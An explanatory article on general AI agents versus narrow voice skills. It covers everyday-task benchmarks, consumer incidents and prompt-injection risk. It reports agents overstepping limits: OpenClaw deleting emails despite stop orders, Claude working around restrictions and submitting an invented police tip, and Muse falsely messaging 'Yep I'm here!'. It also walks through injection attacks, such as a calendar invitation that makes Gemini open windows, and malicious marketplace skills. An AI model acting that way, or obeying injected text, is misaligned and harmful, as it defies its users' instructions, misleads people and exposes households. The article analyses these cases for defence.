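The obvious remedy is to handle timers, lights and "stop" with ordinary code and use the language model for everything else. Amazon now takes a similar view. Tran said that a language model is "overkill" for "Alexa, stop", and that Alexa+ uses many smaller, purpose-built models alongside the large ones.

9to5Mac blames the combination of fixed and generative systems for Alexa+'s early unreliability, and reports that Apple abandoned its first attempt to merge the two in Siri. They are hard to combine because even a short command can depend on what came before it. If Gemini is answering a question while music plays, "stop" could refer to either. Google decided in May that the command should silence the answer and leave the music on. The meaning of "turn them back on" depends on which lights the user just turned off, and "how about now?" can be a question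 about a timer. The fixed code and the model therefore need a shared, up-to-date record of what is playing, what is running and what the user last said.

Deciding which requests count as routine is easier, because one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Sending a simple command to the language model makes the user wait a little longer, while sending a complicated request to the fixed code may produce the wrong action. A cautious designer would therefore give the fixed code only complete, familiar commands that name a real device or an exact time, and send anything doubtful to the model. Households would still get most of the benefit, since music and device control made up so many of the requests to classic Alexa.

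The model can also write a rule once and leave ordinary software to run it. Wroclawski asked Alexa+ to turn on his backyard lights if a camera detected motion in the middle of the night, and it created a routine that does this between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Given the benchmark scores, models will get a fair number of such rules wrong. But a rule is short, the user can read it before it takes effect, and a correct one will work the same way every night. Automations such as Google's "raccoon near trash bin" do not offer that consistency, because a model has to interpret the camera's picture each time.

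Fixed code is also useful after the model has chosen what to do. Alexa+ tried to send an Uber to the wrong address even though it had the right home address. A few lines of ordinary software could have compared the two addresses and asked Wroclawski which he meant.

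## How well do general agents handle everyday tasks?

General agents have their clearest advantage on errands that involve several services, such as rescheduling the plumber. For *MYPCBENCH*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026) read 2,749 descriptions of what people use OpenClaw for, taken from its Discord server, and turned the suitable ones into 184 test errands. Of these, 68% involve more than one app, which gives some idea of how often people want this kind of help.

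In one task, the user has booked trips to Jamaica and Barbados about four weeks apart and wants to know whether their credit card can cover both. In another, the agent has to read a dormant fan club's group chat, find colleagues who might join, draft them an invitation and add a watch party to the calendar. Developers probably wouldn't write a voice skill for either task.

The 68% is not an estimate for ordinary households, because people who discuss their AI agent on Discord are enthusiasts and the researchers dropped requests that needed an app they had not built. About a third of the errands stay within one app, where a good banking or calendar skill might be enough.

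The agents were only moderately good at these errands, and they did worst on those that involved many apps, which most need a general agent. They worked on a simulated computer belonging to Michael Scott, the manager in the television comedy *The Office*. The computer had 17 imitation websites, 2,398 emails and 1,812 bank transactions. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of six models, fully completed 55.4% of the errands, but only 36% of those that involved seven or more apps. GPT-5.5 fully completed 29.3% overall and 4.5% of those with seven or more apps.

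Those models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones are better at operating a computer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra needed roughly 40 minutes per task, down from 75. That is fine for an errand the agent runs overnight but too slow for turning on a light.

### What people would pay for

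Owners of early smart speakers mostly asked for music, facts and control of their devices, but the tasks people would pay for help with are rather different. In *LifeVal*, a study for OpenAI, Yang, Proehl and colleagues (2026) asked Americans the most they would have paid in 2025 for a perfect digital assistant's help with each activity on a list from official time-use surveys. They estimate a total of about $1.7 trillion a year across 148 categories. Household activities and services, including finances and home repairs, make up $505 billion of this, and caring for and helping others makes up $329 billion.

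The value is spread over so many kinds of work that a handful of skills could not provide much of it. But the total is a poor guide to what today's products are worth, because the researchers told respondents to imagine an assistant that knows their preferences perfectly and "does not make any mistakes". They also discarded the answers of 2,011 of the 3,837 respondents for failing comprehension or attention checks.

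OpenAI used the survey to choose the subjects of its benchmark, which has 169 tasks. The task writers drew on their own lives. They had to have done each job several times and lived with the results for more than a year, and they shared their ChatGPT histories to give the model being tested information about them. That model works with simulated websites and accounts, and GPT-5.6 scores its work against the task writer's list of requirements. An action earns credit only if it happened, and a model that breaks into the simulator's internal controls gets zero. On a sample of 30 attempts, the average score was 83.6% from human graders and 84.2% from GPT-5.6.

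OpenAI models' scores on LifeVal, a benchmark of everyday tasks, rose quickly and then levelled off. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 49.3%. GPT-5.4 reached 73.0% in March 2026, GPT-5.6 reached 80.0% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 80.6% in September. Park (2026) extracted these figures from OpenAI's charts for *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크*, a post on the Korean PyTorch forum.

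Outsiders cannot check these numbers. OpenAI has described its method, but Park could find no public copy of the tasks. The company tested only its own models, so the scores don't show whether Claude or Gemini would do better. OpenAI also said it had used LifeVal over the past year to guide improvements, so part of the rise may come from tuning models for this kind of task. The examples it has published are flattering. *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准* (杨, 2026) gives examples such as finding a kindergarten (93.1%), organising flood volunteers (98.0%) and planning meals for a diabetic parent (90.4%), all well above the average.

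The models often failed to use information they had about the user. They met only a third of the requirements that depended on a fact in the user's past conversations, compared with 56% of those that depended on background notes supplied with the task. When the researchers moved facts from those notes into the past conversations, the success rate fell from 56% to 42%. The models often searched the history by keyword and missed what they needed. Long memory is one of the main attractions of a general assistant, so this is a serious weakness, although better search might fix it.

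Yang and colleagues also found that GPT-6 Astra more often left a required action undone, or reported that it could not find or verify something. They link this to the model being better aligned, but a user who wanted a form submitted may still be annoyed.

### Partial credit and finished errands

LifeVal's 80.6% is the average share of points Astra earned, not the share of tasks it finished. On MyPCBench, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 earned 81.8% of the points but finished only 55.4% of the errands. Small error rates add up, as they do in Alexa+. If a model has a 95% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, it has only about a 66% chance of meeting all eight requirements of a task (0.95⁸).

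Whether partial credit or all-or-nothing scoring is fairer depends on the task. A shopping list with nine of its ten items is still useful, but a benefits application missing a required document may be useless until someone adds it.

*EVERYDAY BENCH* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a pass rule between the two. Agents use the live web to complete 77 tasks in shopping, travel, research, health and other subjects. An agent passes a task if its work scores at least 85% overall and no part scores below 3 out of 5. One task asks the agent to find a studio flat to rent. It can recommend any suitable property, but it has to calculate the monthly cost correctly and back up the rent and move-in date with the property's own listing.

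Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for the best result, each passing 54.55% of the tasks. Across all 23 combinations of model and software, 32.30% of attempts passed. Even the best agents lost more points on research than on anything else, often because they claimed more than the page they cited supported.

Good answers also became outdated. When the researchers graded the same work again 20 days later, the average score fell from 69.0% to 63.0% because prices, availability and other details on the web had changed. A household with a three-week-old shortlist of flats should probably ask for a new one.

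### A hundred messy workspaces

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) bases its test on more than 10 million requests that users of personal AI assistants agreed to share for research. Software grouped similar requests. GPT-6.1 Sol then read 100 requests from each of the 250 largest groups, kept the 233 groups that made sense, and wrote a short scenario for each.

Developers then built a realistic set of files and apps around a scenario. Two people had to approve the setting before the developer could write the task. Automated reviewers, with trial runs by two models, checked that the task was fair and hard enough. Two senior reviewers then had to accept the finished version. The team dropped any task that failed review more than three times.

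The result is 100 tasks with short requests, typically 43 words. A typical workspace is cluttered with 188 files, including emails, receipts, chat logs and calendar exports, and some workspaces contain phishing emails or outdated records. Ordinary software tests check the work on ten tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol judges the other 90 against a list of requirements, and the agent fails a task if it misses any requirement.

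Each of 12 models attempted every task in five harnesses, three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort. One model could not run in one harness, which left 59 model-harness combinations and 53,100 attempts. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average pass rate (62.5%), followed by Claude Fable 5.2 (61.9%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (61.4%). GPT-6 Luna had the lowest (18.8%). Average pass rates varied much less between harnesses, from 42.9% to 45.2%.

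One task shows how strict the grading is. The user wants a restaurant that everyone in a dinner party can reach, afford and eat at. A saved listing shows Marlowe Bistro as open, but an email confirms that someone has hired the whole restaurant that evening. Baan Thai has a table, but at the farther of its two branches. The agent has to notice these problems, recommend one restaurant and name the files that showed the budget and the timing.

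The agent chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts (98%), but only 152 attempts (29%) passed. Another 331 failed only because the agent did not name the files, and they got the same grade as a recommendation for a closed restaurant. Someone who just wants dinner would be happy with nearly all of these answers. But the request did ask for the files, and a user who can see which email ruled out Marlowe Bistro can check the choice in seconds. Most of the tasks have a similar requirement, so the 62.5% probably understates how often the agent got the substance right.

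The judge is fallible too. It agreed with human annotators on about 90% of individual requirements. GPT-6.1 Sol also helped write the scenarios it was tested on, which is not ideal, although it did not come first.

### Safety failures and omissions

More than half of the requirements the judge applies concern safety, meaning that the agent should avoid a harmful or forbidden step. When booking a clinic appointment, for example, the agent may use a private calendar entry to pick a time but must not reveal the entry in its reply. Of all attempts, 15.7% failed at least one safety requirement. The rate was 9.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 12.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 20.6% for Gemini 4 Carbon, which came fourth on overall passes.

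Of the 26,151 attempts that met every correctness requirement, 2,589, or about one in ten, broke a safety requirement. A user who checks only whether the job is done would accept these attempts.

Some of the safety failures are omissions. Among the tasks meant for public release, the requirement agents failed most often was to keep a child's school pickup covered, which 79.5% of attempts failed. An answer that never mentions the pickup fails just as one that cancels it does. Koc and colleagues say that six of the ten safety requirements agents failed most often in that group can be failed by omission. Forgetting the pickup is a bad mistake because it could leave a child waiting at school, but it differs from doing something forbidden. Other failures were active errors, as in a task about reconciling freight bills, where 40.3% of attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment.

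The 15.7% is also only approximate. When annotators reviewed a sample, they overturned 7 of the judge's 17 safety failures and 3 of its 84 safety passes. Because passes are far more common than failures, there could easily be as many missed failures as false alarms. The grading also doesn't measure the severity of harm, so a small breach of privacy counts the same as a large wrong payment.

None of this measures a consumer app directly. The five harnesses were Claude Code, Codex, Hermes, OpenClaw and Pi, and the researchers left Meta's own Muse harness for a future comparison. They tested two models called Muse Wonder, presumably Meta's, which averaged 47.4% and 39.7%. Those scores are a weak guide to the Muse app because they depend on the harness. The better model scored 38.1% in Claude Code and 56.0% in Pi. The agents also worked through a command line and direct connections to apps, whereas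 Muse and Dots often have to use websites. If an app pauses for approval, the user might catch some of the mistakes before they do harm.

### Why success depends on the task

An assistant that averages 62.5% might have that chance of success on every task, or it might do some tasks almost every time and others almost never. The repeated attempts in ShellBench make it possible to tell which is closer to the truth.

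GPT-6 Astra passed all three attempts at a task 48.8% of the time and at least one attempt 75.1% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 62.5% chance of success, those figures would be about 24% (0.625³) and 95% (1 − 0.375³).

| Three attempts at one task | If every attempt had a 62.5% chance | GPT-6 Astra in ShellBench |
|---|---|---|
| All three pass | 24% | 48.8% |
| Some pass and some fail | 70% | 26.3% |
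| None pass | 5% | 24.9% |

Astra's three attempts all ended the same way in about three-quarters of cases. The true consistency may be a little higher, since Koc (2026) points out in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* that some of the variation may come from the judge. In a separate check, the judge graded 40 pieces of work repeatedly and gave 6 of them both a pass and a fail.

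The same figures imply that a single try helps a user predict how Astra will do on the next attempt at the same task. For the overall rate to be 62.5%, the mixed results must consist of about 14.8% of tasks with two passes and 11.5% with one. Astra's next attempt therefore succeeds about 86% of the time after one success and about 23% after one failure. If attempts were independent, both figures would be 62.5%.

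A household would therefore do better to track which jobs the agent has done well than to rely on its average score. Asking again after a failure is unlikely to work, so it makes more sense to supply the missing information, connect the missing app or do the job by hand. Real errands vary more than ShellBench's repeat runs, which used identical files each time, so success with one plumber's booking page is weaker evidence that the agent can handle another's.

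Other tests found large differences between types of task. In *VibeLifeBench* (2026), a test of long-running life tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 51.1 on shopping but only 21.8 on team building. Shopping, travel and renovation were the easier subjects for all seven models, while team building, rentals and exam preparation were the hardest. The best model also varied by type of task on EverydayBench, where GPT-5.6 Sol led on looking things up and Fable 5.1 led on planning.

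Whether delegating is worthwhile also depends on how long the result takes to check. Suppose an errand takes 20 minutes by hand, and the user checks every result and redoes the failures. At a success rate of 62.5%, delegating saves time only if the check takes less than 12.5 minutes (0.625 × 20). That limit rises to about 17 minutes for a job that Astra has already done correctly once, and falls to less than 5 minutes for one it has failed.

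This assumes that a failed attempt does no harm before the user catches it. The assumption is reasonable for comparing televisions, because the user can check a price in a minute and a wrong answer does no harm until somebody buys. It is much weaker for reconciling payments, where checking the result means redoing much of the work and a mistake can send money to the wrong place. A cautious household could let the agent prepare the figures but have a person make the payment.

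### Ten million users and a reluctance to share cards

Many people have tried a general agent. According to Koc and colleagues, Meta reported in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse within six weeks of its launch. Shopping was the most common use, and people often connected their email and calendars. There appears to be no comparable figure for Dots. Muse was free to American adults at launch, and the number of people who set it up doesn't show how many kept using it. Smart speakers also sold well to people who later lost interest in them.

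Most people surveyed about letting AI spend their money are wary. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports a Vogue Business survey in which 31% of respondents said they would hand their shopping to an AI agent that understood their taste and purchase history. Only 24% trusted chatbots' recommendations and summaries, and 72% would not share their card details. Respondents were more receptive to an AI that helps with shopping than to one that does the buying. Sataua gives no sample size, and people who answer a fashion publication's survey may enjoy shopping more than most.

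These answers are compatible with shopping being Muse's most popular use. If 31% of American adults felt the same way, that would be around 80 million people, far more than have set up Muse. Shopping with Muse can also mean searching and comparing, which people seem happier to delegate. When Muse reaches the checkout, it shows the total and waits for the user's approval before paying.

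## How do mistakes change when one assistant can use every account?

Asking for approval at the checkout catches unwanted purchases. An assistant that can also read email, change the calendar and write to strangers can make many other kinds of mistakes, even when nobody is attacking it.

### Counting the paths between tools

If an assistant has ten voice skills that share nothing with each other, a tester has ten functions to check. If a general agent has ten tools and can pass information from any one to any other, the tester has 90 ordered pairs of different tools to consider (10 × 9). The order matters because reading a bank balance and then sending an email is different from reading an email and then making a payment. There are also 1,000 possible sequences of three calls (10³), since the agent can use the same tool more than once.

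| Skills or tools | Functions to check if isolated | Ordered pairs if connected | Three-call sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 125 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 20 | 380 | 8,000 |
| 40 | 40 | 1,560 | 64,000 |

These figures measure how much there is to check, not how dangerous the assistant is. Most pairs are harmless, such as reading the weather forecast and then setting a timer. A pair threatens privacy when one tool reads private data and the other can reach other people. If four of the ten tools read private data and three others send data out, 12 of the 90 pairs could leak something. Removing two of the sending tools would cut those 12 pairs to four, while leaving 56 pairs in total.

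A single function can also do serious harm, as when Alexa sent a family's private conversation to one of their contacts. In *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), Veronica Rivera, who studies privacy at Georgia Tech, compares using an agent to handing someone your keys and a to-do list. She says the risk depends on which keys you hand over.

With separate skills, the user carries information from one to the next. People make mistakes too, but they have a chance to notice when something looks wrong. An agent can carry its own error into later steps. If it opens an old booking confirmation while rescheduling the plumber, it may phone the wrong firm and then tell the user's partner about an appointment that doesn't exist. Approving a plan in advance doesn't prevent this. In *4 major reasons you won’t catch me using Meta’s Muse*, Grush (2026)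 imagines a user who approves a sensible plan for a business report, but the agent then misreads one source and distorts the whole report.

### Misread authority

Sometimes an agent acts on a wider permission than the user thought they had given. Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day in late September 2026. He was selling a computer keyboard and hoped to avoid the bargaining. Muse agreed on a price with a buyer, gave him Robb's address and arranged a pickup.

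*Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) gives the timeline from a message Muse sent to Robb. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 p.m. and messaged several times. At 9:27 Muse replied "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was not available. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Robb says he heard about this only late that night, after Muse had also apologized to the buyer from his account and offered to try another day.

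At first Meta and Robb disagreed about the cause. David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, said that when the company had investigated similar reports, it had consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Robb replied that Muse had asked him about the sale only after the buyer had arrived. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, pointed out that the screenshots could not show whether Muse had exceeded its permission.

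The cause was a standing permission. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), Robb had given Muse his building's address as a pickup location and chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages. When he reviewed the activity with Meta, he learned that this choice covered a reply template containing the address. He had assumed that answering questions was separate from inviting a buyer over. Singleton said Meta's review found "no breach of privacy controls". Robb says Meta plans to make the permission prompt clearer.

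Both accounts can be true, because Muse had permission to send the messages but Robb had understood that permission differently. During a sale, a message can accept an offer or commit the seller to being at home, so permission to send messages matters more than it sounds. Muse has separate checks for sending email and making purchases, but a Marketplace reply can have equally serious consequences.

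A clearer prompt would not have fixed everything, because the permission let Muse reply to the buyer but doesn't explain why the reply was false. Grantham-Philips reports that Muse also seemingly suggested to a buyer of another item that Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum. Meta acknowledged that error, which ordinary software could have caught by comparing the offer with the minimum.

A bundle of narrow skills could have made part of the same mistake. In March, Meta (2026) announced an automatic reply for Marketplace that answers questions about availability using details from the listing, including the price and pickup location. If a seller had entered a full address, the reply could send it to strangers. But the seller can preview and edit the reply, and a function that only repeats the listing can't accept an offer or tell a buyer that someone is at home. It also can't haggle,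 which is what Robb wanted it to do. Sood sees a use for an agent that negotiates within a set price range, but not for one that arranges a pickup in person.

### Lost instructions

An agent can also receive the right instruction and then lose it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked OpenClaw to go through her email inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval before doing anything, but it began deleting emails.

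The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the exchange on his blog. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it to stop, and she did so again at 6:02 and, in capital letters, at 6:03. The agent carried on, and one of its notes read "Keep looping until we clear everything old". OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, reports that Yue had to intervene physically and that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. Fortune (2026) reported that the researcher Kate Crawford told the Mobile World Congress the agent had deleted the entire inbox, but that was probably an exaggeration.

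Yue blamed compaction. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session reaches that limit, the harness compresses the earlier material and continues with the shorter version. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and the compressed version left out her instruction not to act. The same wording had worked well on a small test inbox, but that trial didn't test whether the instruction would remain after compaction.

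Compaction probably isn't the whole explanation. The messages telling the agent to stop were new, so compressing older text should not have removed them. Either the harness did not pass them to the model in time or the model continued despite them. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* adds that Yue had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files. She thought she might have missed one but had not confirmed this.

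An agent's speed makes this kind of mistake worse. Grush cites a coding agent that deleted an entire database and its backups in nine seconds. Yue had a few minutes and knew what was happening, but could not stop the agent by messaging it from her phone or computer.

A bundle of narrow skills could also delete hundreds of emails, for example if a function that deletes everything older than a given date were given the wrong year. But a function that only lists suggestions has no delete command, so it could not have turned Yue's request for suggestions into deletions. It also could not have judged her emails one by one, such as by keeping a five-year-old message because it contains a boiler guarantee.

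Yue could have got most of the agent's help without this risk by giving it read-only access, as OpenAI does when a dot starts research by itself. The agent could still have read the emails and recommended which to delete. She would then have had to delete them herself or grant further access, which is a fairly small inconvenience for a job like this.

### Excess persistence

Much of an agent's usefulness comes from its persistence. If the calendar entry for the plumber has no phone number, a good agent searches the user's email. The same persistence causes trouble when the obstacle is a restriction that someone imposed on purpose.

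Less than a day before announcing Dots, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over its behaviour in testing. TechSpot reported that Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised actions. Dots launched on the existing GPT-6 Astra instead. The delay shows that OpenAI considered the problem serious, but not how often households would have encountered it. Too much restraint also causes failures, as GPT-6 Astra's unfinished actions on LifeVal showed.

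Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) gives examples of excess persistence on real websites, some of them run by US federal, state and local agencies. In several cases Claude used a technical workaround to get past a limit instead of stopping. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, and considers them significantly less severe than cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier in the year. It still turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

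The report also describes Claude submitting a sensitive form when it should not have. Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates the incident to 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page mentioned an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description of the killer.

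The police said the tip went to spam and never reached investigators. Bonifacic (2026), in *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police*, found no sign that it had diverted police resources. But two months passed before anyone detected and reported the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

Persistence only partly explains this case, because nothing prevented the model from submitting the form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and sending anything destructive, but those instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A list of prohibitions allows any action its writer forgot, a problem that a narrow bundle avoids because it can perform only the functions on its list.

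A bundle with a skill for reporting crimes could submit a false tip if a user dictated one, but it would not make up a witness or look for a way around a restriction. If its one call fails, it returns an error. But it also can't fill in a form, such as a council's page for reporting a missed bin collection, unless a developer has built a function for that form, and filling in tedious forms is among the errands people would most like to hand over.

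Anthropic's cases come from testing and internal use, so they are weaker evidence about consumer products than Robb's experience. The model that sent the tip was working through automated tasks, with no real errand to complete and no household to consult, while a consumer agent can usually ask its user.

### Accidents within a single service

None of these accidents required access to every account. Muse was working within Marketplace, OpenClaw through email, and Claude on the public web. The harm came mostly from how much freedom the agent had within a service, and very little came from data passing between services. A household that connects only one account still has to decide what the agent may do there.

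Mistakes that cross accounts may be common too, but they are harder to notice. Robb found out about the pickup because a buyer turned up, and Yue could see her emails disappearing. Someone whose agent mentions a medical appointment in a message to their employer might never know. ShellBench checks for such leaks, and its results show that an agent can complete a task correctly and still fail on safety.

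The known cases are also poor evidence of how often agents go wrong. Robb reviews technology for an audience and Yue works on AI safety, so their mishaps attracted more attention than most people's would. Millions of people have set up Muse, so even a low error rate would produce many incidents. But nobody has published a count of the errors or the successful errands.

### When the agent can question a command

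A general agent can also prevent mistakes that a narrow skill would make. Suppose the user asks to move the plumber to Thursday, forgetting that they fly to Lisbon that morning. A calendar skill moves the appointment. It may read the new date back first, but that only checks whether it recognized "Thursday" correctly. An agent with access to the user's email could find the flight confirmation and ask whether someone else will be at home.

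Programmers can add some of these checks to a fixed skill. For example, calendar software can warn about overlapping entries. But it will miss the flight if the booking exists only in an email, and nobody can write a rule for every fact that might make a command unwise. A language model can compare the request with whatever relevant information it finds, including combinations of facts that no developer considered.

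There is decent evidence that agents can do this. In ShellBench's restaurant task, agents nearly always trusted the email about the private booking over the listing that showed the restaurant as open. The dot that spotted a forgotten invoice went further, because nobody had asked it to look.

Agents don't do it reliably, though. Even when the information is available, they may not look for it or see why it matters. In another ShellBench task, most attempts left a child's school pickup uncovered or never mentioned it. Muse arranged the sale without checking whether Robb would be home, which a human helper would probably have asked first.

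An agent only needs to read to notice a conflict, but most of the damage in these cases came from sending or deleting something. An agent that can read widely but change very little would keep most of its ability to spot the Lisbon flight, and it could not delete an inbox. It would suit someone who mainly wants a warning before they make a mistake, but not someone who wants the errand finished overnight.

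Letting an agent read many accounts reduces the user's privacy even if the agent never acts on what it finds. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Grantham-Philips that a user can withdraw access later but there is "no taking back" data the agent has already seen. Robb has since disconnected Muse from most of his apps, which limits what it can do for him but does not by itself erase what it has already read.

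## Does generality make an assistant easier to attack?

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in an email, web page or other untrusted content, hoping the agent will follow them. This is a greater risk for a general assistant than for a narrow skill, because the assistant reads more text from strangers and can do more damage if an attack works. The best models of 2026 resist nearly all the attacks in their makers' tests, so the difference in risk is smaller than it was, but it still matters for an assistant that reads thousands of messages a year.

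### One stream of text

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an attack in which a database runs text typed by a visitor as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but language models have no equivalent safeguard. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that the software joins the user's request and the web page into a single sequence of tokens, and the model can't reliably tell which parts it should follow. Training can make a model less likely to follow instructions in a web page, but this learned behavior sometimes fails.

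The damage from an attack depends on what the model is connected to. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent that can change a database.

A classic voice skill is hardly exposed to instructions hidden in the data it handles. The trip planner receives only an intent and three values, so if an attacker's instructions ended up in the destination slot, the skill would search for a city by that name and fail to find one. A calendar skill would read a malicious event title aloud, which might puzzle the user but could not make the software do anything else. Similarly, text in a user's inbox could not control a timer skill. Voice skills did have other weaknesses, such as impostor skills with similar-sounding names.

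A language model can also work within narrow limits. Home Assistant, a popular open-source program for running a smart home, has a built-in interface through which a model can only send intents to devices that the user has exposed to it. An injected instruction could then only operate those devices, which would still be serious if they included the front door lock. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, decided against this interface because it excluded all administrative tasks, and they wanted agents that could recover from faults such as failed automations. They connected their agents to a broader interface, which made the agents more useful but also increased the damage a successful attack could do.

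### Three conditions and the Rule of Two

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and has some way to send data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta." Even an agent that can't send email may meet the third condition if it can load images from the web, because an attacker can have it put stolen data in an image's web address.

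| Assistant or function | Private data | Interprets strangers' text | Can send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer skill | No | No | No |
| Classic calendar skill | Yes | No, it only reads it aloud | No |
| Classic messaging skill | Contacts | No | Yes |
| Web research agent with no accounts connected | Only what the user types | Yes | Yes |
| Email agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Muse or Dots with email connected | Yes | Yes | Yes, with approval for some actions |

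A narrow skill seldom meets all three conditions, while a general assistant meets them as soon as the user connects an email account. But the number of functions does not itself matter. An agent that only handles email meets all three, because anyone can write to the inbox, the inbox is private, and the agent can reply.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) turns Willison's argument into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should be able to do no more than two of three things: process untrustworthy input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what the agent does. The rule also covers attacks that don't send the attacker any data, such as getting an agent to unlock a door or delete files.

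Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to forward the contents of the inbox. Its designer can stop the attack by removing any one of the three properties. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, but then it would miss the first message from a new plumber. It could work without access to the real inbox, but then it couldn't manage the user's mail. The third option is to let it write only to trusted recipients or have the user check each draft, which is probably the only practical choice for most households.

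Meta acknowledges that users may approve requests without reading them, that the rule does not prevent an agent's own mistakes, and that it suits background work poorly because nobody is there to approve anything. Ten months later the company launched Muse, which works in the background. Its approvals for emails and purchases fit the rule. But Robb's "Allow Always" setting for Marketplace let Muse read strangers' messages, use his address and reply without asking him each time. With that setting Muse had all three properties, so under the rule it would need some other reliable check. An attacker could have written to the same account, although Robb's buyer was not one.

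### The calendar invitation that opened a window

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) provides the clearest demonstration on a consumer assistant. The researchers attacked Google's Gemini on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. They used their own accounts, and any physical effects took place in their own homes.

In one attack, the attacker needs only the victim's email address to send a calendar invitation containing instructions for Gemini. When the victim asks Gemini what is on the calendar, Gemini retrieves the events, and the invitation's text enters its context. Gemini then follows the instructions and calls the tool that controls the home. Researchers used this method to open windows, turn on a boiler and control lights.

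The attack would have failed if separate skills had handled the calendar and the home controls, because the skill that could open a window would never have seen the invitation. Gemini could do both, and the text it read in the invitation influenced how it used the home controls.

Nassi and colleagues demonstrated 14 such threats, using emails and shared documents as well as invitations. Some, such as deleting calendar events, stayed within Google's services. In others, Gemini opened different apps on the victim's phone, which let the researchers stream video of the victim through Zoom or find the victim's location through the browser.

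The paper rated each threat by its worst effect on the victim's money, daily life, safety or privacy, and by how easy it was to carry out. It reports that 73% of the threats were rated high to critical, although its own list has 10 of 14, or 71%. The ratings don't measure how often anyone tries these attacks. The paper says one reason the industry had taken them lightly was that few had occurred in the wild.

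The researchers reported their findings to Google in February 2025. In a response included in the paper, Google said it had added stronger confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers that look for injected instructions, and that these defences had reached all users before the study came out. Google described the attack techniques as "theoretical", though the researchers had recorded all 14 on video.

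Nassi and colleagues estimate that the defences they recommend would reduce every threat to medium or lower, but this doesn't show how well the defences Google deployed work. The estimate is also sensitive to small changes. They score ease of attack from 0 to 3 on six measures, such as equipment and expertise. With the recommended defences in place, the scores add up to 7, an average of 1.17, which is just below the 1.2 cutoff for "unlikely". One more point on any measure would make the attacks "moderately likely" and move six of the 14 threats, including the open windows, back up to high.

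### Malicious packages in skill marketplaces

An attacker can also put instructions in a skill that the user installs, instead of waiting for the agent to read an invitation. Anyone can publish agent skills in marketplaces such as ClawHub, which serves OpenClaw.

The security company Koi audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, according to Intelligibberish's *341 Malicious Skills Found on ClawHub* (2026). These were designed to steal passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that give programs access to online services. They made up 12% of the skills audited, but one attacker had published 335 of the 341. Excluding that attacker's skills, 6 of the remaining 2,522 were malicious, or about 0.2%. The higher figure mainly reflects how easily one person could publish malicious skills in bulk, and neither figure measures how many people installed one.

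Snyk, another security company, confirmed 76 malicious packages by human review, and eight were still available when it published its findings. The store was growing too fast for careful checking. By Snyk's count, new skills rose from fewer than 50 a day in mid-January 2026 to more than 500 a day by early February. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an account that published, as late as 17 May, two malicious skills aimed at users of the financial charting service TradingView.

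The harmful part of an agent skill may be plain English. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* says that many malicious packages rely on prompt injection, which ordinary malware scanners often miss because they look for harmful code.

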